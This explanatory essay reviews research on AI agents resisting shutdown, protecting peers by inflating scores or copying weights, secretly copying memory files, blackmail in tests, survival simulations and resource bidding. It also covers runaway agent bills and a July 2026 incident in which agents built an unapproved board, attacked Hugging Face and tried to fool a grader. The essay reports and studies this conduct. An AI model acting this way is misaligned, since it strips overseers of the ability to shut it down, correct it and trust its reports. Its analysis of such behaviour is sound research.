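Knowing about a peer also changes how agents treat their own shutdown. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had four models evaluate themselves when a shutdown was at stake, with and without information about a peer. GPT-4o protected itself in 1 per cent of trials without a peer and 43 per cent with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 2 and 83 per cent. Potter and colleagues found the same pattern. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1 per cent of trials when it knew of no peer and 31 per cent when it knew of one. In some of its written reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash gave the peer's welfare as a reason to avoid shutdown, writing that the peer would "lose its partner".

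The low rates of resistance among agents working alone are evidence against the goal-pursuit view, which predicts that even these agents will resist. They don't refute it, because the tasks were short and an agent gains little by surviving when its task is nearly over. A fairer test would give the agent an ongoing role with months left.

The higher rates with a peer give some support to the bureaucratic view's claim that groups behave differently from individuals, but not to its explanation, because nobody had divided the work or hidden the costs. A few paragraphs about another agent were enough to change the result.

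### What the agents seem to be protecting

An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, repeated the main experiments on five of the models, with 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. It confirmed that peer-preservation occurs and mostly increases with trust, but the size of the effect was less consistent. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash in its own unchanged set-up, it could not reproduce its published figures either, possibly because Google had changed the service. The 99.7 per cent figure is therefore best read as a result for one version of one model.

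The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, agents protected the employee about as much as the AI peer, so loyalty among AIs is an unlikely explanation. A general reluctance to cause harm, which safety training might have extended too far, fits better. Potter and colleagues list this reluctance as a possible cause, along with role-play, imitation of the training data and a real motive to preserve other models. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team did not know which was right.

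Some of the behaviour might be ordinary caution. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to clear a server that is about to shut down and that holds what looks like the only copy of a very large file of weights. A careful human worker might also save a copy before deleting the file. The follow-up tested this by replacing the weights with a large customer database and telling the agent that the company no longer needed it. If agents save the weights much more often than the database, caution about valuable files cannot be the whole explanation.

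The follow-up also added explicit instructions, such as to grade strictly from the data or to leave the system's settings alone. The paper's full title says that models resisted "in defiance of user instructions", so clear wording did not eliminate the behaviour. In another variation, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5 ran in coding tools that companies use, with 100 trials per scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied its peer's weights. In these trials the user said they were leaving and told the agent not to ask for clarification, which ruled out checking with the user, the most sensible response to a doubtful deletion.

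Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason Kimi K2.5 protected its peer. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports that in 99 per cent of the transcripts in which it did so, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and then gave a justification. Written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why a model acted, but these cases are hard to read as failures to notice what the operator wanted.

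Among five Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, the smaller ones generally showed more peer-preservation. If the behavior came from better reasoning about goals, we might expect it to grow with capability instead. More reasoning effort increased peer-preservation in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

Ordinary training did not remove this behaviour either. The replication measured the open model OLMo-3-7B at three stages of training and summed its rates of the four kinds of misbehaviour. The total changed little (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), but copying of weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while behaving differently when unmonitored rose from 0.7 to 5.0. This is mild evidence against sceptics who expect retraining to remove resistance. It is only mild because the model is small and its developers were not trying to train the behaviour away.

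### Palisade's shutdown tests and the reply

Much of the debate about shutdown goes back to experiments that Palisade Research published in 2025. A model worked through maths problems and was told partway that asking for the next one would shut down its machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after being instructed to allow it. Turner reported in *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* (Live Science) that Palisade's researchers admitted they had no robust explanation.

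In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda proposed that the instructions were unclear. The user had asked the model both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop it from solving them, without saying which mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar test, varied the wording, and ran 1,000 trials of Gemini 2.5 Pro on each version.

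| Version of the test | Trials in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
| --- | --- |
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the problems are finished | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure overstates the model's resistance, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediately proceeding with the shutdown as a failure, including an attempt to submit the answers early. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 trials.

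Palisade clarified its instructions and found that some resistance remained. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than their own. They concluded that models are very sensitive to the wording of instructions, so this test cannot detect a mild preference for survival even if one exists.

A commenter on their post defended the goal-pursuit view, arguing that the model did work out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing. This was the reasoning Omohundro and Bostrom described, the commenter argued, and a clear instruction merely outweighed it. The commenter added that operators cannot write an instruction against every harmful step that might help with a task. The reply was that the model had a reason to avoid this shutdown during this task, and that nothing in the results pointed to a wider drive.

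The last row of the table is probably the most useful to someone running subagents. The reason to resist disappeared once the task was over, which supports giving subagents finite tasks instead of standing roles.

Finding no resistance in 1,000 trials also does not rule out rare cases. If the true rate of resistance were 0.3 per cent, 1,000 trials would still produce no cases about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, a company that shut down 1,000 subagents a month could see three cases a month.

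### What newer models do

The evidence on 2026 models is mixed. Kahn describes a March 2026 Google DeepMind study that found models schemed to preserve themselves mainly when the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. Without such language, the risk fell to almost nothing, and the researchers noted that companies' real prompts hardly ever contain it. Song said her team's prompts did not contain it either.

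The prompts in the peer experiments told agents to keep working until they had nothing left to do. This instruction seems unlikely to explain the inflated scores, because the task was to score the peer accurately, and an agent that cared only about finishing its task would have had no reason to save the peer.

Lynch and colleagues looked for failures in models available up to July 2026. In one of their simulations, an operator shutting down a Gemini agent asked it to close its open work and write a final post. Its instructions were to accept a shutdown gracefully, but it saved a public copy of its memory files without permission. When the operator told it to remove the copy, it secretly made another.

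The agent tried harder to preserve its notes than its current run, which fits Bostrom's point that a software agent has little reason to preserve any one copy of itself. The evidence is a single transcript from a deliberate search for bad behaviour, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

The same report has better data on differences between models. In a simulated AI laboratory, agents had objected to an experiment that would change another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one of 20, while ten other models never did so in 200 runs. Several of those ten blocked or altered the experiment but told the team. Such large differences between models of roughly similar ability suggest that training matters more than capability. However, the researchers refined the scenario partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they may have missed versions that would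 have led the other models to interfere secretly.

### Worlds in which agents have to survive

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple creatures gather food on a grid. Each agent used energy whenever it moved or waited, and died when it ran out. The researchers didn't instruct agents to survive, but they did tell them in the prompt that they would die without energy and could "attack and kill" other agents to take their energy.

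In the harshest version, two agents started next to each other with little energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. Adding a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7 per cent.

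Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o may have had a real survival instinct, which mentioning a game suppressed. It is at least as plausible that GPT-4o had no such instinct, because a robust one should not depend on a single sentence. The experiment also seems to have had only six trials per condition, since every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth. GPT-4o therefore probably attacked in five trials without the mention of a game and in one with it. If the mention had no effect, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

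A second experiment tested whether agents would risk their survival to complete an assigned task. Agents had to fetch treasure, and in some trials they had to cross a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly. In those trials, compliance fell from 100 to 33 per cent for GPT-4o and two smaller models, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead. The prompt left unclear whether an agent could live long enough to collect the treasure, so the agents that turned back might have reasonably judged the task impossible. As with the Qwen models, the more capable agents mostly showed less self-preservation, contrary to Bostrom's prediction.

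The six agents in *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) come closer to persistent subagents. They ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks, with lasting memory and no assigned task. Each model call used part of an agent's energy budget, and an agent that exhausted its budget counted as dead. The agents could publish work, message one another and try to earn money.

The agents woke at regular intervals, which the researchers eventually let them set themselves. Early on, waking every five minutes used up most of one agent's daily budget overnight. Setting the interval gave agents a lot of control over how long their money lasted. If each waking cost 3 cents and an agent did nothing else, a starting balance of $600 would last 69 days at five-minute intervals and more than two years at hourly ones. With a fixed budget, an agent survives longest by doing less, which is the opposite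 of what Niskanen's bureau does.

The researchers also changed how the underlying software described the agents. It had called each one an assistant and included a clause against pursuing self-preservation or acquiring resources. The researchers removed the clause and told the agents that they were artificial life. Unprompted activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues accept that they cannot separate what emerged by itself from the effect of the new description. The agents could also read about the project online, which may have influenced their behavior.

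Even so, none of the agents earned enough to outlast its initial balance, and in May the researchers began paying a basic income of $15 a day. The first money any agent earned was $5, on day 85, when a stranger bought a book of its essays. The agents lasted because people chose to pay for them. They did devise a plan for moving an agent to a new host if the others agreed that its old host had died, but the researchers saw no attempts to escape their control or seize resources.

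In studies like these, the designers created the threat to the agents' survival and, in OpenLife, also removed an instruction against self-preservation. The studies therefore cannot show that an ordinary subagent would start trying to survive, though they can show what agents do once survival is at stake, how well they do it and how models differ. The results fit fairly well with the sceptics' view, which is that survival behaviour appears where somebody has introduced it. They also mean that an operator could introduce it by accident, for instance by telling a subagent that its role depends on staying within a budget.

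### Whether the agents are acting out a story

The main objection to nearly all of this evidence is that the models may be playing a role. An agent that finds a memory file about its excellent relationship with a colleague, followed by a notice that the colleague is about to be deleted, might reasonably infer that it is in a story where it is expected to save the colleague. In Google DeepMind's shutdown tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. It did so in 89 per cent of the trials in which it was told to allow the shutdown and did not comply.

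Suspecting a test does not always make agents behave worse, though. Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the laboratory experiment about as often when it mentioned a possible test (seven of 12 runs) as when it did not (four of eight). They also cite work in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test. In a scenario where models had blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, its rate of blackmail then rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Artificial tests may therefore understate some problems and exaggerate others.

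An agent could also act out the same story in real work. If an orchestrator inflates scores to protect its colleagues, the company has the same problem whether or not the model is imitating characters in its training data. The objection is stronger against the measured rates, because real subagents seldom come with a written history of trust games.

Researchers have begun to make the settings more realistic. *AutoHoney* and Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* both place opportunities for misconduct in real codebases, where an agent has less reason to suspect a test, but researchers still plant those opportunities. Companies close real subagents all the time, and systematic records of those closures would be better evidence.

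An operator could choose working subagents at random and tell some that they will be permanently terminated and others that they will be temporarily paused. Both groups face an interruption, so any extra delay, objection or copying of files in the first group would be a response to termination itself. Comparing new subagents with old ones would show whether resistance grows with age. If 1 per cent of subagents resisted, an operator would need about 300 terminations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. Detecting a difference between a 2 per cent rate among new subagents and a 4 per cent rate among old ones would take roughly 1,100 of each.

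Inflated scores would be easier to measure. An operator could have two copies of the same agent score the same real work, and tell only one of them that a low score would shut down the subagent that produced it. If the informed copy consistently gave higher scores, the operator would have found peer-preservation without relying on a fictional company or story.

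## Whether agents use more resources the longer they run

Agents can use more resources the longer they run, but the known causes are mostly mundane, such as a loop or a growing conversation history. On the bureaucratic view, an agent will claim more and more resources while its workload stays the same. The closest thing to a test of this is SCARCE, in which Kumar and colleagues had coding agents bargain over a shared machine. The agents asked for more time in later tasks, but starting with more resources gave only some of them a lasting advantage. The experiment was also short, with at most 100 minutes of working time per agent.

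### Five agents and one machine

In SCARCE, five agents each have to rebuild a different computer program from scratch. Each agent gets a working copy of its program and the documentation, but no source code, so it has to run the program to find out what it does. It can run the program only on a machine that all five agents share. The tasks are so hard that the best model on the benchmark's public leaderboard fully solves only 4.5 per cent of them.

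An agent normally has 25 minutes and 1,000 credits for each task, and the others cannot see how much of either it has left. Whenever it needs the machine, it enters a round of negotiation:

1. Each agent that wants the machine states which place in the queue it wants, how long a slot it needs (up to 300 seconds) and how many credits it bids.
2. It gives reasons for its request.
3. It may exchange private messages with the other agents.
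4. The agents vote on the order of the queue, and a scheduler turns their votes into a timetable.

Agents are instructed to rank requests mainly by price, highest bid first. Every agent that gets a slot pays its own bid, whatever its place in the queue. An agent's clock stops during negotiation but runs while it waits for its slot. In one round, three agents each asked for 120 seconds and bid 250, 220 and 150 credits. They agreed to go in that order, so the lowest bidder faced a wait of up to 240 seconds but kept more credits for later.

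When an agent's time runs out, it learns its score and writes a report on what it did. It reads that report before its next task, for which it gets a new program and a new allowance of credits. An agent can do up to four tasks in a row. The five agents have separate jobs and no orchestrator, so SCARCE can show how agents compete for resources but not how a subagent would persuade an orchestrator to give it more.

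### Longer requests in later tasks

On average, agents requested more time as the tasks went on. Kumar and colleagues ran many of their variations on the open model GLM-5.3, and the averages for that model suggest where the increase came from.

| Task | Seconds requested, agents near their deadline | Seconds requested, agents with time to spare | Bid, agents near their deadline | Bid, agents with time to spare |
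| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 92 | 70 | 101 | 46 |
| Second | 78 | 72 | 131 | 39 |
| Third | 70 | 131 | 70 | 225 |
| Fourth | 89 | 125 | 219 | 236 |

Agents near their deadline requested about as much time in the fourth task as in the first, while agents with time to spare requested 79 per cent more.

The longer requests appear to fit the bureaucratic view, because the tasks were of the same kind throughout, but the experiment also gave agents ordinary reasons to make them. The prompt for the report included instructions to list the strategies that had not finished the task and to stop using them. No agent finished its first task, whichever model it used, so an agent that had asked for short slots had good reason to try longer ones. Longer slots also cost no extra credits, because agents paid for their place in the queue, not for the length of the slot. However, a long slot used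 up the agent's own working time, and the instructions included a warning against asking for more than the agent needed.

An agent that requests longer slots does not necessarily use more machine time. One 120-second slot gives it as much time as two 60-second slots, with less negotiation.

Even so, longer slots mean longer waits for the machine. If five agents each take 81 seconds, the average of the two groups in the first task, the last in the queue waits 324 seconds. If they each take 107 seconds, the average in the fourth task, the last waits 428 seconds. An agent that expects a longer wait has a reason to ask for a longer slot, which lengthens the wait for the others. Requests could therefore grow even if no agent wants more than it needs for its own task, but the experiment did not test this.

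In the first two tasks, agents near their deadline bid two to three times as much as the others, as one would expect, but in the third they bid less than a third as much. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the agents had become better at recognising when they had too little time left to finish, and so gave way to the others. The gap almost closed in the fourth task, at 219 credits against 236, so this finding depends mostly on the third.

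The lower bids are mild evidence against the idea that agents grab resources as their end approaches. The evidence is only mild because more machine time could not have postponed the deadline, and because the agent would keep its role after the deadline and carry its report into the next task.

### Agreements that outlast a round

Kumar and colleagues were mainly interested in "emergent institutions", which they define, following the economist Douglass North, as rules, norms or commitments that agents devise themselves and that affect who gets resources in later rounds. For example, two agents with equal bids might agree that one goes first now and the other goes first next time. One agent wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment" when it honoured such a deal to its own disadvantage.

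These arrangements depended on memory. GLM-5.3 agents with memory traded favours in 18 per cent of rounds, formed coalitions in 27 per cent, showed loyalty to a coalition in 6 per cent and showed concern for their reputation in 6 per cent. Agents without memory did none of these things. Kumar and colleagues write that the arrangements require memory across tasks, but their figures for agents with memory match those they give for a single task. Remembering earlier rounds of the same task may therefore be enough.

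This comparison covers only one model, but it is relevant to persistent subagents because they persist partly through memory. If the result holds more widely, an operator could break up alliances between agents by clearing their notes.

Some coalitions excluded other agents. An agent would support its partner for a slot over a rival that had made a similar request in similar circumstances. This happened in 6 per cent of rounds with GLM-5.2, 3 per cent with Kimi K3 and 2 per cent with Claude Opus 5. If the same thing happened in a company, a long-serving subagent could get more computing time than a new one simply because it had allies. This is the closest SCARCE comes to showing entrenchment. But all five agents started together, so none had seniority, and Kumar and colleagues leave the effect of newcomers to later work.

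Other agents gave resources away. In one round, the highest bidder let a rival go first because the rival had only 0.7 seconds to spare before its deadline. This may not suit the bidder's principal, who never agreed that the agent could give up its place.

The coalitions also tended not to last. Later in a run, the agents usually got into bidding wars. Between the first and last quarters of a run, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits with GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 with Kimi K3. The higher bids raised the price of going first without adding any machine time. Kumar and colleagues think the reports may have contributed to this shift, because they encouraged agents to abandon any strategy that had not finished the task, including cooperation.

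Rules lasted longer than coalitions in one version of the experiment. When agents could revise their bids during a negotiation, the rate at which they made or cited rules rose from 33 to 73 per cent over three tasks. When their bids were fixed, it fell from 48 to 37 per cent. A typical rule was to break ties by task number. Downs expected rules to accumulate in ageing bureaus, but these rules probably saved effort, since repeatedly revising bids takes many messages.

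All of this varied considerably between models. The older and cheaper models showed almost none of the relationship-based behaviour and mostly used simple conventions, such as letting the shortest job go first. Giving GPT-5.6 Luna more room to reason made no difference. Kumar and colleagues expect emergent institutions to become more common as models improve, but have not established whether they help or harm the work. They also used other language models to classify the behaviour, so the percentages are best read as approximate.

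### Whether a richer agent stays ahead

In another version of the experiment, one agent received 1,500 credits for each task while the other four received 1,000. The table shows how often the richer agent won first place in the queue and, in brackets, how many rounds it took part in.

| Share of its credits left | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 66% | 45% (78) | 84% (44) |
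| 33–66% | 25% (28) | 33% (3) |
| Less than 33% | 11% (28) | 53% (17) |
| All rounds | 34% (134) | 73% (64) |

Five equally matched agents would each win 20 per cent of the rounds they all entered. The richer GLM-5.3 agent won well over 20 per cent at first, but less than 20 per cent once it had spent most of its credits. The richer Luna agent rarely ran low on credits, and won more than half of its rounds even when it did. Kumar and colleagues do not know why the models differ.

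The fall from 45 to 11 per cent provides little evidence about how agents change the longer they run, because it happened within a task and the agent's credits returned to 1,500 at the start of the next. It shows that an agent with a fixed allowance can spend it too quickly. Across all rounds, the richer GLM-5.3 agent still did well, taking 34 per cent of first places with 27 per cent of the credits.

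The more important limitation is that agents in SCARCE got the same allowance however they behaved, so winning gave them no extra resources for later. A government bureau, by contrast, can use this year's activities to argue for a larger budget next year. A more direct test of the bureaucratic view would be to let agents request their own allowance for the next task and check whether the requests grew faster than the work.

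When agents started with equal credits, success showed little sign of leading to more success. In the three models with published figures, the most successful agent took 25 to 28 per cent of first places, and the winner of one round won the next 34 to 39 per cent of the time. Kumar and colleagues call the second result roughly what chance would produce. That is right if about three agents compete in a typical round, but if all five compete, chance would produce only 20 per cent.

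### Three runaway bills

Outside the laboratory, the most widely repeated evidence of growing costs is a handful of very large bills. The details mostly point to faults rather than to agents seeking to spend more.

The best-known case involves four agents that a company used for market research in 2025. Two of them messaged each other in a loop for eleven days, and the total bill came to $47,000. The story comes from a first-person account by an engineer whom RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names as Teja Kusireddy. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) identifies the company as GetOnStack and says it later developed a platform for deploying such agents. GetOnStack therefore has a commercial interest in the story.

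Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* reproduces the account, in which the weekly bill rose from $127 in the first week to $18,400 in the fourth. Retellings that list all four weeks put the middle two at $891 and $6,240, so the total is only $25,658, not the $47,000 in the title. The rest may have come after the fourth week, or one of the figures may be wrong.

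The timing is also odd. If the loop ended at the end of the fourth week or later, it began no earlier than the third. By then the weekly bill had already risen sevenfold, from $127 to $891, so the loop cannot have caused that increase. The agents might have had more customers or done more work for each one. The number of research reports they completed each week would help to explain the increase.

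The second case involves an accounting agent at an unnamed financial company. The primary source is *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered it for the trade press, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the details. The agent was resolving anomalies in a ledger when it found a record with a corrupted empty value. Its formatting tool failed, and it kept trying to correct the record. In less than an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, at roughly $3 each, and disrupted live transactions.

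Churchill thinks that nobody had told the agent when to give up, and that a limit checked before every call would have stopped it. The agent was persistent, but all its spending went on one record. It took on no new duties, and the company had no reason to keep the loop going once somebody noticed it.

The third agent bought far more than it needed. In May 2026, its operator gave it full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobby network whose members mostly use small, cheap servers. The primary source is network engineer Lan Tian's post *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided the job required five large servers with 48 processors each, plus equipment to share the load between them. It then submitted the order repeatedly,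 creating duplicates. The operator noticed about a day later, when a $6,531.30 charge appeared on their card. Amazon eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

Most of this came from a bad estimate the agent made at the start, which a fault then multiplied. It is closer to Niskanen's prediction of a bureau that is too large than to a bureau that grows with age. But Lan Tian's post also describes the agent building a website about the behaviour of people in the network's chat channel. That looks more like real expansion, because scanning the network didn't require a website. People in the channel were toying with the agent at the time, so they may have prompted some of the extra work.

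### How to tell a loop from expansion

An agent that expands its own claim on resources takes on new work, as the test watcher did with its dashboard, and each addition gives it a reason to ask for more. This differs from a loop, which repeats a step without getting closer to a result, and from an oversized order, which costs too much from the start. A loop is easy to end once somebody finds it because it makes no progress, but an agent that has expanded may have a plausible reason for everything it spends.

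Cost can also rise with age simply because of how agents work. Splunk's *The Hidden Cost of Agentic AI* points out that agents resend their full history at every step. If each step adds k tokens, the total an agent has sent after n steps is

k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1)/2.

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent rereads its full history every time, it processes 210,000 tokens over 20 steps and 820,000 over 40. Doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the total, even if every step is equally useful. The number of tokens processed per step stops rising when the agent condenses its history, and restarting the agent with short notes brings it back down.

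The most useful measurement for separating these cases is resource use per unit of useful output over time. Suppose the test watcher's useful output is the number of real faults it finds each week. The table gives four invented histories, with the tokens it used per fault.

| What happened to the watcher | June | September | December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The project grew | 200,000 for 4 faults (50,000 each) | 1 million for 20 (50,000 each) | 2 million for 40 (50,000 each) |
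| It got stuck in a loop, since repaired | 200,000 for 4 (50,000 each) | 2 million for none | 200,000 for 4 (50,000 each) |
| It was oversized from the start | 2 million for 4 (500,000 each) | 2 million for 4 (500,000 each) | 2 million for 4 (500,000 each) |
| It expanded | 200,000 for 4 (50,000 each) | 1 million for 4 (250,000 each) | 2 million for 4 (500,000 each) |

In three of the four histories, the watcher uses two million tokens a week in December, so the latest bill doesn't distinguish them. Total spending over the six months is also the same in the history where the project grew and the one where the watcher expanded.

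A high bill may not come from an agent at all. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month but was charged $14,000 in one day. Thieves had stolen its access keys and used them to run AI models.

The measurement works only if somebody other than the agent decides what counts as useful. If the team counted reports instead of faults, a watcher that filed more reports would look more productive as it expanded. Counting faults is also imperfect, because a well-made program has fewer of them as it matures, so the watcher would use more resources to find each one even if it were doing its job perfectly. Comparing the watcher with a new subagent would correct for this, because both would be checking the same program.

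Researchers could make a small version of this measurement with SCARCE by dividing the machine time each agent used by the progress it made on its program, then comparing the first task with the fourth. For agents that companies use, researchers would have to track the same subagents for months and include those that operators shut down, because shutting down the ones that use the fewest resources would raise the average for the rest.

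## Whether habits and projects pass from one agent to the next

Agents do pass habits and projects to one another, including projects that serve no purpose. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Much of the work passed from one agent to the next through written notes. But a habit can also come back without being passed on. Agents had used a similar board in June, and after OpenAI erased it, new agents that had never seen it built their own.

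### The July 2026 incident

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of agents' behaviour in the incident. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI examining a copy of the board and the records of about 1,300 agents.

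On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It intended each agent to work alone, but roughly 1,200 found the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on one research model, which OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

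The agents that sought help usually had a task that was impossible to complete as instructed. They soon worked out the correct answers using a method the instructions prohibited, then sought help getting the automatic grader to accept those answers. The attack on Hugging Face began with a search for information about the grader.

### A successor with a larger budget

The agent that set up the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself and asked for the first agent's notes. The first agent wrote in its reasoning that the second could "take over research", and posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The first agent was still running, so the second could also ask it questions, unlike a subagent that inherits only a file.

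The successor relied on what it received. For example, it noted that its predecessor had already inspected one piece of code, so it did not need to look again. The handover saved work, but it also passed on a mistake. The founder warned that the grader would check how an agent got its answer and reject any answer obtained by the forbidden route. The agents had inferred this from the benchmark's paper. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

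Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool a check that did not exist. This is the clearest case so far of successors continuing a project that nobody needed. It fits the bureaucratic view, which explains it by the fact that no single agent could see the whole. The goal-pursuit view explains it about as well, because the agents were all trying to pass. The mistake was also hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, before it could tell the others how it had done.

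The successor became an orchestrator that no person had appointed. While it was active, it sent about 10 per cent of the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

The successor also revived work that others had dropped. On the morning of 9 July, several agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments to find out how the grader operated. Interest then faded, and the project lapsed for much of a day. It resumed because the successor read the agents' reports and put a series of other agents in charge of trying again. Most attempts failed, but early on 11 July one of them revealed a small detail about the grader.

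### Rules that spread across the board

The agents developed rules for working together. They used HOLD to tell others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposed action, and they made an "owner" responsible for each shared file or line of work. In one case, when the group was only days old, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to make changes. The teammate recalled that another agent in a similar position had waited and then acted, so it announced a countdown and restored the file when it heard no veto. The owner later thanked it for taking over.

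Other agents ignored the rules or followed them only in form. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that somebody had changed its work despite its HOLD.

Some practices needed more than one attempt to catch on. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox because replies were getting lost on the crowded board, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent created one too, apparently independently, and agents working on the same task began sending messages to it. The earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found came around eight hours after that. By the end of 13 July, about 19,500 messages had gone through mailboxes.

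The practice of signing messages spread faster. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, an agent began signing its messages with a cryptographic key so that others could verify the sender. Nineteen agents published keys within two and a half hours. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, which is the kind of empty procedure Merton described.

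A later set of agents then rediscovered the board and adopted the earlier agents' practice of signing. This is probably the incident's best example of a practice passing to a new generation, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate it because it happened after the period OpenAI had set for them.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, and several agents ended or disabled their own runs this way. The successor assigned long-running agents to recruit volunteers that had little budget left. One early volunteer promised to report back after its test, but its record stops immediately afterwards. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

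Recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told the agent that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, and urged it to "please honor commit". The agent seems to have gone through with the experiment. A different agent still had a very large budget and worried that stopping would throw away its chance of passing. After others pressed this agent, it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

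Not every agent agreed to such trades. The agent that first proposed the grader experiments cancelled its own experiment shortly before submitting its answer. It estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and that the risk to its own task was perhaps more than 20 per cent.

Many volunteers believed that they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer. Suppose such an agent puts its chance of passing at 2 per cent and thinks its experiment will raise the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each. It gives up 0.02 expected passes to gain 0.3 for the group, which is a good trade if it cares about the others' results as much as its own. But without the check that the agents feared, a volunteer that already had the answer would have been almost certain to pass, so it was giving up nearly one expected pass to gain 0.3. The mistake in the founder's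 notes may have made this bad trade look attractive.

These agents put the shared project ahead of their own runs. That fits Bostrom's point that a software agent need not care about any particular copy of itself, and it resembles the experiments in which agents protected a peer more readily than themselves. However, the agents had different tasks, so preserving the project did not always serve their own goals. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the models to collaborate with other agents in some cases. The volunteers may have treated a recruiter's request as a legitimate instruction.

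Helping others was also a less common motive than the examples of volunteers might suggest. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack during its busiest hour for recruits, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

### What happened when OpenAI erased the messages

Agents were using a message board by 26 June. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the software that hosted it with a fresh copy, which OpenAI says erased every message. The new agents started at about 21:00 on 7 July. Within 20 hours some of them had a new board, and six hours later PHASEONE10841 set up another without knowing about it.

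The agents could not have learned this from the erased messages, so clearing the notes was not enough to end the habit. OpenAI's researchers said the models involved had tended to improvise such boards since at least May, including during training. Selection in training may have spread the habit, which would then have survived in the model's weights, but the investigation did not cover training. Another possible explanation is that a capable agent will usually ask other agents for help when it is stuck and notices them nearby.

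The agents probably did lose their accumulated findings in the erasure. But the new group built up its own within days, so the loss caused only a brief delay.

Ending the runs had a bigger effect on the project. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, probably because of an outside process. The group lost all eleven agents that an automated analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

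The founder had been able to brief its successor because their runs overlapped. The coordinators that stopped on 12 July had no chance to do this, and the project suffered much more. An operator who wants to end a group's project should therefore probably stop all its agents at once, because replacing them one at a time lets each brief the next.

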